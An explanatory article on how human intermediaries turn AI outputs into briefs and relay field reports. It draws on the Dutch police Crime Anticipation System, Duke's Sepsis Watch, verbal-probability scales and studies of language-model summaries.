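# Human intermediaries in human-AI teams and their effect on oversight

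## What an intermediary does and who else is involved

A human intermediary in a human-AI team is a person who passes information between an AI system and the people who decide or act, in one or both directions. The system's output may be a score, an alert, a ranking, a forecast or a draft plan. In many organisations, the person with authority to approve an action never reads that output. They get a written or spoken brief from someone who has read it, and their chance of catching a mistake by the system depends largely on what that brief contains.

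In an invented example, a flood-response team's forecasting desk runs an AI model at six on a winter evening. The model gives a 70 per cent chance that the river will top its embankment by four in the morning, and its map shows the deepest water east of the railway. The planning officer reads the map. She also knows that a care home opened in one of those streets in the autumn and that roadworks have closed the nearest bridge. She drafts a plan to move the care home first, by the northern road, and clear the other streets by midnight. The commander reads one page, asks two questions and approves it. At nine, crews radio the officer that water is coming up through the drains west of the railway, where the map shows dry ground. She tells the forecasting desk, which checks its drainage data and runs the model again.

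The model is the system here, and the forecasting desk is its operator, meaning the people who run it or set its tasks. The commander is the decision-maker, with authority to approve or refuse the action. The crews are field staff, the people at the place where the action happens. The planning officer is the intermediary.

She translates the model's output for the commander by selecting from it, interpreting it, adding context and making a recommendation. Intelligence officers in the Dutch police did similar work when they turned crime predictions into patrol plans. She also relays what the crews saw on the street to the forecasting desk, without deciding anything about it. People can relay a system's output too, as nurses did when they passed on alerts from Sepsis Watch, a hospital system for spotting sepsis early.

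A failure in one direction can hide a failure in the other. The nine o'clock radio call is the only evidence that evening that the map is wrong. If the officer assumes the problem is a single blocked drain and doesn't pass the report on, the desk has no reason to run the model again, and the commander's next brief will use the same wrong map.

### Users, overseers and decision-makers

An intermediary reads a system's output on somebody else's behalf, whereas an ordinary user consults the system for their own purposes and acts on the result. The commander would be an ordinary user if she opened the map herself. The distinction is old in business computing. *APL and Decision Support Systems* (1976), a report on software for managers in the trade periodical *EDP Analyzer*, listed nine roles that people play around such software. They included the "feeder", who supplies data and often gets no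 direct benefit from the system, the "user", who communicates with it directly, and the "decision maker". The list has no entry for an intermediary, but in its terms an intermediary is a user who works for the decision maker, and the flood crews are feeders.

An appointed overseer has the job of watching the system and the power to step in. Legal writers often distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in a particular automated decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the process. A system with humans "off the loop" runs without either. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines "in the loop" broadly enough to include many supervisors. Its definition does not require the person to be effective, because laws often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything useful there.

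The planning officer falls somewhere between these categories. She takes part in each evacuation decision, but nobody has appointed her to oversee the model. She may well notice that the map is wrong, though she may not have the time to look for errors or the authority to make the forecasting desk listen. A commander who assumes that "planning has checked it" may be relying on a check that nobody was assigned to do.

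The officer recommends plans, but only the commander has the authority to approve them. In practice, the distinction between intermediary and decision-maker can blur, because a commander who signs every plan without reading it effectively leaves the decision to the officer.

The people who choose the model are also involved, though less directly. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) separates this "strategic" decision-maker from the "practical" one who handles individual cases. In its example, an employment service uses an algorithm to predict a job seeker's chances of finding work and recommend a measure such as a training course. A labour-market specialist reviews the recommendation and makes the final choice. If the specialists are free to depart from the recommendations, the strategic decision-maker has no control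 over what the system achieves. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when specialists may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, there are situations in which the strategic decision-maker picks the wrong algorithm by not accounting for the specialists' behaviour.

In that model, the specialist both reads the output and decides, so there is no intermediary. But the reasoning also applies to a planning officer whose commander usually follows her advice. An agency that compares two flood models on accuracy alone may buy the one that serves it worse, if its planning officers would override the more accurate model when it is right. The proof shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

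One person can hold several of these roles, as EDP Analyzer noted of its own list. In a small town, the planning officer may run the model herself or hold the commander's authority overnight. Each time roles are combined, one fewer person reads the reports or the plan. If she is also the operator, nobody else sees the crews' reports, and if she is also the decision-maker, nobody else reads the plan before it takes effect.

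### Why organisations create the role

Outputs are often hard to interpret. Crootof and colleagues give several reasons: trade secrets law protects some algorithms, developers keep some training data confidential, and some models are too complex for a person to follow. The planning officer cannot see how the flood model works any more than the commander can, but she may have experience with it. If she has watched it through forty storms, she might know that it tends to predict floods too late on small, steep streams, which is very useful to a commander seeing the map for the first time. She still wouldn't know why the model produced tonight's map, and if she claimed to, she would be making up a justification after the fact.

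Decision-makers also use intermediaries because they are busy, a reason that predates AI. In *Decision Support Systems*, the proceedings of a 1980 meeting, Fick and Sprague trace the idea of interactive software for managers' less structured problems to the early 1970s. EDP Analyzer (1982) looked for executives who used the terminal themselves, as suppliers' sales literature showed them doing, and in nearly every case found an intermediary who worked for the executive. It drew heavily on Steven Alter's doctoral study of 56 systems in 25 organisations, where intermediaries often shielded decision-makers from the details of the software, the database and the mathematics. In one commercial system for media analysis, secretaries and junior analysts accounted for about 50 per cent of use, intermediaries with a limited range of decisions for 35 per cent and decision-makers for 15 per cent, an unusually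 high share for decision-makers. Managers with more staff were less likely to use the terminal themselves. By 1982, one company had a standing group of a manager and two staff to improve the analysis that reached its decision-makers.

A manager in 2026 can question a language model in plain English, so the skill of working a terminal no longer explains much of the need for an intermediary. Lack of time still does, as with a flood commander who has a dozen other calls to make or an officer approving targets with the help of Maven, the US military's AI targeting system. The early enthusiasm is also a useful warning against expecting too much of human-machine teams. Alter, in *Why is Man-Computer Interaction Important for Decision Support Systems?* (1977), reported that the expected "synergy" of man and machine had not been dramatic enough to justify the attention it got.

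The remaining reason is that a person may know things that are not in the data. EDP Analyzer's *Computer Support for Managers* (1979) observed that only a small fraction of what managers needed to know came from the computer, and that the fraction was smaller for more senior managers. Computers hold far more now, but still not everything a manager needs to know. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for it. The care home is another example of a fact missing from the data.

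In a simple model by Tschiatschek and colleagues, a person's full situation splits into recorded features $X$ and everything else, $H$. The algorithm computes a prediction $P$ from $X$ and recommends a treatment. The human reviewer sees both and also knows some of $H$. The reviewer can improve on the recommendation by using $H$ well, but $H$ also includes things like race, which the law may bar the algorithm from processing and which the reviewer may act on without meaning to.

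An intermediary adds a step to this model. The commander sees only a brief that mixes $P$ and $H$. "Move the care home first" came from the officer's local knowledge and "clear the streets by midnight" came mostly from the map, but they look alike in the brief. Unless the officer marks where each recommendation came from, the commander cannot tell which ones to doubt if the model turns out to be wrong.

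### The nine functions of a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a person in an automated decision rarely explain why. They identify nine possible reasons. The list is illustrative, and one person can serve several functions at once.

| Function | What the person is there for | The planning officer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit a general result to a particular case, or counter bias | Yes: she adds the care home and the closed bridge |
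| Resilience | To take over from the system, or stop it, when it breaks down | Only if she can still plan from river gauges and paper maps |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | Partly: the commander's reasons come from her brief |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected as persons and not as data | Slightly: residents rarely deal with her |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | The commander carries it, though blame may reach the officer |
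| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A danger, if nobody acts on what she writes |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Yes, whether or not anyone wants it |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | To link the system with the people who use it | Yes: this is the core of her job |

The interface function is the closest to what an intermediary does. The article's examples include a tax adviser, who enters a client's details into specialised software and translates its jargon and conclusions, and a physician, who turns a patient's vague account of symptoms into formal terms for an algorithm. Crootof and colleagues treat the function as an edge case because someone who only enters data or reads out results may appear to take part in the decision without doing so.

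That seems right for a clerk at a counter, but it seems to understate the planning officer's role. She chooses which parts of the map the commander hears about and proposes what to do, so she shapes the decision even though she doesn't make it. It would be fairer to place her under both interface and correction, and partly under justification.

The combination matters because the functions require different things. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while justifying a decision requires insight into how the system reached its result but no power to alter it. The planning officer can change the brief but not the forecast or the commander's decision, so her corrections take effect only if the commander accepts them or the forecasting desk acts on them. The functions can also conflict. If she spends an hour comparing the map with the river gauges, the plan improves but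 the evacuation is delayed.

Even a reviewer who can change the result may miss many errors. In the 2010s, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, at times with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure the reviewers' effect, but an error rate of 44 per cent after review is still poor.

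An intermediary's position is most awkward when it comes to accountability. According to Crootof and colleagues, holding a person responsible may be legitimate when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. On a good night the planning officer has the information, judgement and time, but she never has the power. Yet her name is on the plan, and she is easy to find afterwards. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of "scapegoating" because these arrangements can fail in ways that the humans in them often cannot control.

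### Oversight, accountability, independent judgement and tight coupling

People who discuss AI often mean different things by "human control." *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, in the communities' first days in January and February 2026. Control was about permissions, limits on what an agent may do and ways to undo its actions in the community devoted to running agents, while in the community that grew up around a social network for agents it was about trust, identity and who answers for what an agent posts. A single analyst assigned the topics to themes, so the finer details deserve some caution, but the ambiguity is familiar enough to justify defining a few terms.

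Oversight is the ability of people with authority to notice a wrong output and to stop or correct what follows from it. Both parts are necessary, so a commander who could call off the evacuation but never hears about the drains does not have oversight.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A person can be accountable without having had any oversight, so accountability and oversight need separate names.

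A person's judgement is independent if it could have come out differently from the system's, because the person used other evidence or reached a view before seeing the output. The commander learns much more from the officer's agreement with the map if she read the river gauges and wrote down her own estimate before opening it than if she opened it first and then looked for reasons to believe it.

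An intermediary is tightly coupled to a system when they depend on it alone for their evidence, the pace of their work and their standing with colleagues, and so easily adopt its errors. The planning officer would be tightly coupled to the flood model if she had no gauges to consult, her deadlines followed its hourly runs, and her colleagues valued her mainly because she can read the map.

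## Turning the system's output into a plan

The planning officer had to extract the results from the system before she could select from the flood map, interpret it, add context and recommend a plan. These translation steps overlap in practice, but each involves its own choice and hides something from the decision-maker.

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) documents this work unusually closely. It draws on 31 months of fieldwork at a police station in a large Dutch city, from October 2016 to April 2019, which Waardenburg analysed with her colleagues Huysman and Sergeeva. She spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence officers, attended management meetings and patrol briefings, and carried out 33 formal interviews. The department had only about 15 full-time employees, so the study is much better evidence of how translation can happen than of how often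 it happens that way.

### The Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to help managers decide where and when to send patrols. CAS divided the country into squares 125 metres on a side and used three years of data for each one. It had 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the population, such as the average house price, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight and adds up the results:

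$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{47}x_{47}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a particular type of crime, the $x$ terms are the variables for the square, and the $b$ terms are weights that the model learned from past crimes. The system compared each probability with set thresholds and coloured the square on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Because the map showed shades instead of the calculated probabilities, some information was lost before any person was involved.

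The police managers, who made the decisions, hardly ever looked at the map. "You lost me at http," one of them told an intelligence officer. The intelligence officers became the intermediaries. They had previously searched police databases on request, a low-status back-office job that required no knowledge of technology or police work.

The police tried CAS in five large cities in 2015, and evaluators from the police academy proposed a new process for these officers. The officers would update the predictions after local changes such as an arrest, add information such as burglars' usual methods, and explain why the system had predicted a crime. The data scientists agreed, but thought the officers could do all this with the maps and the police databases, without understanding the model. The officers therefore had to explain predictions without being able to see how the model had made them.

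### From a map to a single slide

To extract the predictions each week, the officers opened the map for every four-hour window and each of four crime types, which took 168 menu selections, and typed what they found into a Word document. A typical entry gave the crime, day, hours and neighbourhood. It did not show how dark the square was on the map, so a manager could not distinguish a strong prediction from one that had barely crossed the threshold.

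*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, the journal article from the same fieldwork, calls the officers "messengers" at this stage. They passed on every prediction because they were afraid of leaving out one that turned out to be right, and they assumed the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use, and a complete list does little for oversight if the people with authority don't read it.

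The officers cut the list from an average of 28 time windows and 56 locations to five windows and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. That last rule removes the predictions that would have added most to what the police already knew from the previous week's crime reports.

Another rule was based on novelty rather than risk. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper on the same police force, describes an officer choosing between four areas that CAS had marked for burglary. Two came up regularly and two otherwise never appeared. She and a colleague picked the two new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored of the usual places and take the predictions less seriously. A commander who sees two locations on a slide will probably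 assume they are the two most dangerous. He can't ask about the other 54, or the rule that removed them, because he doesn't know they existed.

*Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, separates two tasks in interpreting an output. A person must understand the output, for instance by knowing the scale of a score and which values are critical, and must evaluate whether it is right. Evaluating a bare score is difficult because proposing a better number would usually mean repeating the calculation behind it.

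The intelligence officers could not repeat the calculation, so they asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. One officer said that even the top three variables would be something. The data scientists gave them a list of all the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a particular square. In 2022, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the police had decided the year before to publish the variables and the pseudocode, but these do not explain why a particular square was red on a particular Monday either.

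Officer Fred explained that the right action depended on why CAS had flagged an area. If the reason was past crimes, he could suggest that patrols drive around there. If the reason was that the residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks. The officers were guessing at the reasons, but they still told managers, in effect, that "it is like this for these reasons", and the managers had no way to tell which reasons were guesses.

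The data scientists said that CAS could not easily display its reasons because it combined so many variables in such complex ways. Waardenburg treats this limit as insurmountable, and notes that in practice even the people who built the model found it opaque. That seems too generous to the data scientists, because in the equation above a variable's contribution to the result is its weight multiplied by its value, $b_ix_i$, so a computer could list the variables that pushed a square furthest above the average. The list would be a rough guide, because many of the variables overlap and a large contribution does not prove a cause, but it would have answered much of what the officers were asking. Part of the difficulty was probably organisational, as the data scientists worked in a different building and met the officers only about twice a year.

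The officers searched police data for explanations with no help from the model. They noticed that when residents had been out all day, a burglary report gave a period such as 08:00 to 18:00. They inferred that CAS used only the start of the period, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. This inference was plausible and useful, but the data scientists rejected the different method the officers suggested.

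The managers especially wanted context. One said that predictions would mean more to him if the officers "dared to add suspects". The officers added details about the area, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes the name and photograph of someone who had been criminally active there. The police had deliberately kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. The officers added such information by hand, and because the slide showed everything together, the names appeared to be part of the algorithm's output.

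Waardenburg and colleagues describe an argument this caused at a briefing in June 2018. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and an officer had found a suspect in the databases and added him to the slide. Several patrol officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him just for nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The patrol officers had relevant knowledge about the suspect, but neither they nor the commander could see that the link between him and the prediction came from one colleague's database search.

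In March 2026, the Dutch justice minister answered a member of parliament's questions about CAS in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026). According to a summary in Gemeente.nu's *Politie stopte met algoritme voor criminaliteitsvoorspelling in buurten*, he said that the outputs indicated the likelihood of crime in an area and did not target people or groups, and that the police always needed additional information and human judgement before acting. This describes the output fairly, but it is less reassuring about the slide, because the suspect's name was added through that additional information and human judgement.

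The last step is the recommendation, which by the end of the fieldwork the officers were presenting as a short piece of advice on a single slide. On one slide, the advice was to test road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations because of disorderly behaviour there, with no source given. Managers often looked at their phones during the presentations, and then mostly did what the officers advised. Someone who approves a slide like this also approves the selection, the guessed cause and the added context, and can't reject just one of these because they see only the advice.

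### How the officers replaced the predictions

The officers who cut and explained the predictions had become "interpreters" in the study's terms, and then became "curators", who replaced the predictions with their own judgements. They had given up on understanding CAS and trusted the police databases more. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool to store police reports, label them and look for patterns. The tool calculated the likely times of crimes from a weighted average of the time windows in past reports. The officers could check how it reached its results, but it could only describe past crime, not make predictions.

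CAS became a second opinion. Officer Wendy said that they would already see a problem, then check CAS and find that its output supported their judgement. She didn't say what they did when the output contradicted their judgement, and a second opinion is of little use if disagreement never changes the advice.

The managers did not know about any of this. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of the intelligence department said at a meeting, because managers just needed a clear recommendation. The data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were still making the CAS predictions meaningful for police work. Patrol officers came to trust the algorithm more. One had heard how many variables it used and concluded that it "must really be a monster". Another preferred advice based on data to that of the local neighbourhood officer, whom he considered subjective.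 The patrol officers were receiving the intelligence officers' own judgements as if they came from the system, which the intelligence officers had largely stopped using.

The intelligence officers' advice may have been better than the system's, since they knew the area and could explain their figures. But nobody compared the two, and the managers never had the chance to decide whether the police should keep using CAS, because they thought they were already following it. The practice may not have been limited to one station. Waardenburg also attended regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and near the end of her fieldwork the officers there together stressed the need to replace the system's predictions. She recommends clear limits on the role and close monitoring, so that officers who are meant to translate the predictions don't end up replacing them.

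### The fall in burglaries and the end of CAS

During the interpreter stage, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent compared with the year before. The station won a national award for the largest reduction, and its managers credited much of the drop to the algorithm.

The figure is weak evidence for CAS. It has no comparison group, such as a similar area where the police did not use the system. Waardenburg suggests that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The award also went to the station with the largest fall, and such an extreme result is probably partly due to luck. Even if the patrols did prevent burglaries, they were following predictions that the officers had edited by removing most of the locations and adding suspects.

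CAS nevertheless went into national use in 2017. According to *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, the Court of Audit found in 2022 that the system did not meet certain basic requirements. The auditors warned that its predictions were likely to be systematically distorted, because the police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively than others.

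The police have since decided to phase out the system from 1 December 2025, according to the *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* page in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms. ANP reported that the police concluded the system's operational value was unclear because it had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success.

Hidden editing would also have made that value hard to measure. If officers drop, change and replace predictions without keeping a record, nobody can work out later which patrols followed the system. With a saved copy of each week's full list, the police could have compared crime in the areas that CAS flagged but officers dropped with crime in similar areas that CAS had not flagged. Because the dropped predictions led to no extra patrols, this would have been a reasonably fair test of whether they were right.

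### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon described the general problem in *Organizations* (1958). They call it "uncertainty absorption" when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The recipient can do little to check whether the conclusions follow, and has to decide how far to trust the person who drew them. March and Simon argue that this gives that person influence. The Dutch intelligence officers fit this description well. Wendy said that her department had gained "a seat at the table", and its slides became shorter over the same period.

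Some uncertainty absorption is necessary, since an organisation couldn't function if people at every level had to reread all the evidence. The officers' first lists absorbed very little uncertainty, and nobody used them. But absorption accumulates. The thresholds in CAS turned a probability into a colour, the officers turned colours into a few locations, and the commander treated a name on the slide as established. Each person received the previous person's conclusion without the doubts behind it.

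A useful rule for an intermediary is to pass on any doubt that could change the decision. If the decision-maker would do the same thing however the doubt was resolved, it can be left out of the brief and kept in the file. The intermediary needs to know the options to apply this rule, so it is better to settle them with the decision-maker before writing the brief.

### When a number becomes a word

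Words for probability also hide uncertainty. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

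US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives each term a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
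| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, a 30 per cent forecast is "unlikely". The directive also tells analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to analyse alternatives. It separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, but the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

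A scale like this only works if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested ways of presenting the directive's terms to 924 people online. Participants' interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time on average with no guidance, and 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. The other formats, a link to the full table and a note that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, did not help substantially. An organisation that adopts a scale should print the range beside the word every time, though a third of readings may still be wrong.

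The wording of a probability can also push readers towards a decision. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people whether a friend should try a migraine treatment. Participants recommended it far more often when experts said there was "some possibility" that it would help than when they said this was "quite uncertain", although people take the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. An intermediary who has already decided what to recommend can choose the phrase that supports the recommendation without noticing.

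The ranges are also wide. A 21 per cent risk and a 44 per cent risk are both "unlikely" under the directive, but a flood commander might well treat them differently.

### Briefs drafted by language models

An intermediary can now paste a forecast and a few reports into a language model and ask for a one-page brief. The model does much of the selecting and interpreting, and the intermediary may not notice what the model left out. Like the commander, she can end up approving a conclusion without having seen the evidence.

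Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how well models preserve the limits of a finding. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Typical errors were changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective", or turning a description of results into advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those written by people to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

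These errors matter a great deal in an operational brief. Dropping a few words can turn "The model predicted a flood in two of five runs" into "the model predicts a flood", and the result still reads well. However, the error rates come from scientific abstracts and may not carry over to flood forecasts.

Leaving things out can be a bigger problem than making them up. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check notes that a language model had written from medical consultations. About 1.5 per cent of the sentences in the notes contained something the consultation did not support, while about 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts had relevant content missing from the notes. The clinicians judged a larger share of the inventions than of the omissions to be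 serious, but omissions were far more numerous. Omissions are also harder to catch, because someone reading a note can't see what was left out of it.

Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced. Newer ones may do better, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so an organisation shouldn't assume the next upgrade will solve the problem. The organisation can test its own model on twenty old forecasts and count how often it keeps the number, the range and the main doubt.

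Asking the model to justify its draft is not a reliable check. Barot describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which a model chose the correct diagnosis in many clinical cases but gave flawed reasons because it had misread the medical images. It is safer for the intermediary to write down the number, its range and the main doubt from the original output before asking for a draft. Otherwise automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, may lead her to accept a draft that omits them.

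### Rewriting a brief

Suppose that on another winter evening, the flood model gives a 30 per cent chance that the river will top its embankment by four in the morning. The forecasting desk has run the model with several rainfall forecasts, and the results range from 15 to 50 per cent. The planning officer thinks 30 per cent is far too high a risk for the residents of the care home. She writes: "Flooding likely east of the railway overnight. Recommend evacuation by midnight." The commander orders crews to clear every street east of the railway. The crews knock on doors and tell people that the river is going to flood.

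Part of that order is right. Let $C$ be the cost of evacuating people, including the risk of moving them, and let $L$ be the loss if the flood comes while they are still there. If evacuation would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

$$pL > C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the cost for the care home is 1 and the loss is 10, on whatever scale the team uses. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the probability is above 10 per cent. The whole range from 15 to 50 per cent is above that, so the uncertainty about the rain doesn't change the decision, and the residents should move.

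In the other streets, most people can go upstairs or leave quickly by themselves. Suppose the cost of evacuating them is 4 and the loss is 10, so the threshold is 40 per cent. The best estimate is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it. The uncertainty about rainfall could therefore change the decision, and it makes sense to wait for the next forecast if there is time. The word "likely" conveys none of this. It means at least 55 per cent on the intelligence scale, so a commander who took it at face value would evacuate everyone. The officer let the seriousness of a flood at the care home affect how she described its probability.

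Her brief could have looked like this:

> **Flood risk east of the railway, 19:30**
>
> I recommend moving the care home now by the northern road, putting crews on standby for the other streets, and deciding about those streets at 22:15. The forecast is a 30 per cent chance (unlikely) that the river tops the embankment by 04:00, and the model's results range from 15 to 50 per cent. The main doubt is where the heaviest rain will fall, which the 22:00 run should narrow down. If the chance is then 40 per cent or more, I would evacuate the other streets. I checked two things this evening that are not from the model. The care home opened in the autumn and has 34 residents, who its manager says take six hours to move, and roadworks have closed the nearest bridge. I rejected evacuating everyone now because it would move about 600 people for a flood that will probably not happen. I also rejected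 waiting for the 22:00 run before moving the care home, because we may not finish by 04:00.

The commander can now disagree with one part of the plan and keep the rest. She might think 40 per cent is too high a threshold for streets with many elderly residents, which is her decision. If she knows the bridge reopened at six, she can correct the route without doubting the forecast. If the flood model turns out to have used bad drainage data, everyone can see that the forecast needs to change but the facts about the care home do not.

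The new brief takes perhaps a minute to read, compared with a few seconds for the old one. The Dutch police managers asked for as little as possible, and a commander who is looking at her phone won't take in the brief, however it is laid out. If the officer has room for only one line, she should keep the number and the doubt that could change the decision: "Move the care home now; flood risk 30 per cent (range 15 to 50), decide on the other streets at 22:15."

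## Passing information between the field and the system

Once the commander has approved a plan, the planning officer sends instructions to the crews and receives their reports. This relaying can go wrong, even though it looks easier than translation because she isn't meant to decide anything. A message can reach someone who can't act on it, or sound more certain than it did when it was sent. It can also repeat a person's own opinion back to them as if it were new information.

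### What goes out and what comes back

Field staff need to know whether a message is an alert that the system has found something or an instruction to act, and how quickly to respond. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes nurses who struggled to find this out. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California gave patients in its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor called BioButton, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. According to Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, the alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how fast they had to respond. The hospital decided against adopting the device after a trial of about a year, and said its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

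Field staff send back observations, corrections and refusals, and each kind needs to reach different people. If a crew sees water in the drains, the forecasting desk should know. If the closed bridge has reopened, whoever keeps the road data should correct it. If a crew refuses to take a boat down a street with live cables in the water, the commander has to know, because part of the plan she approved is no longer happening.

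It also matters whether a report reaches a person or enters the system as data. The nine o'clock radio call about the drains reached a person at the forecasting desk, who had to act on it before the map could change. A form that fed the crews' reports straight into the model would have changed the next map automatically. But the form might have had no box for "this could just be leaves in the grating", and the map could have shown a whole district as flooded because of one blocked drain.

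A report to a person can include doubts, but it may be forgotten when that person's shift ends. Data entered into the system lasts longer and spreads further, and so do any mistakes in it. "I've reported it" can mean either telling a person or entering data, so the officer should find out which happened.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, about one in five admitted patients develops it, and about one in ten of those dies in hospital. A previous warning system there showed staff pop-up alerts, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the hospital's next system, Sepsis Watch, in which a nurse screened the alerts and telephoned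 the doctor.

Every hour, a deep learning model used the electronic health record to estimate each emergency department patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes whether a patient already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A tablet app showed each patient as a card, coloured black if they met the criteria and red, orange or yellow if they were at high, medium or low risk. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. At the threshold for a red card, the model's positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so a nurse who relayed red cards would be relaying a false alarm about four times in five.

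The system went live in November 2018. Nurses from the rapid response team, which looks after patients throughout the hospital, used the app to monitor the emergency department remotely in 12-hour shifts. For each black or red card, the nurse called the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, who decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. The doctors never saw the app. If the doctor said no, the nurse moved the card to a "Screened" list. If the doctor said yes, the nurse moved it to "Treatment", followed the tests and antibiotics over the next few hours, and wrote a note in the record for the doctors who would take over.

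The designers had not planned for the nurses to read the patient's chart before calling, but the nurses began doing so as "due diligence" because they expected questions. They looked up the patient's complaint, history, test results and medication, and told the doctor about these as well as the colour. One nurse said she looked mostly for the notes the emergency staff were writing. Reading these notes made her better informed but less independent of the doctor she was about to call.

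Information passed less well from the doctor back to the system than from the system to the doctor. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe model inputs such as age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, test results and treatments, so an order for antibiotics could change the next hour's score. If a doctor said the patient was only having a flare-up of lung disease, the nurse moved the patient's card to another list, but the doctor's remark was not one of the model's inputs. At first, the nurse could type the reason as a comment only when she moved the card, and in no more than 80 characters. In January 2019, the team raised the limit to 200 characters and allowed comments on every patient.

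### What the nurses and doctors reported

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019. All 15 volunteered, and four had helped develop the programme, so the interviews may give too favourable a picture of it.

The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did and found it more accurate than the score they had used before. The doctors complained about false alarms and missed cases, and one remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. This difference was probably partly due to the information each group received. The project team gave the nurses data on the programme's success, and one nurse described meeting patients on her own unit whom the app had flagged earlier. The doctors received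 calls about patients they were often already treating. Several asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the model had caught, which suggests that they heard little about whether the alerts had been right.

The nurses developed their own ways of making the calls welcome. They discussed patients from the same part of the department in one call and avoided calling during shift changes. Some began by asking whether it was a good time to talk, and some mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had prepared. Many said it was important to be brief, direct and polite.

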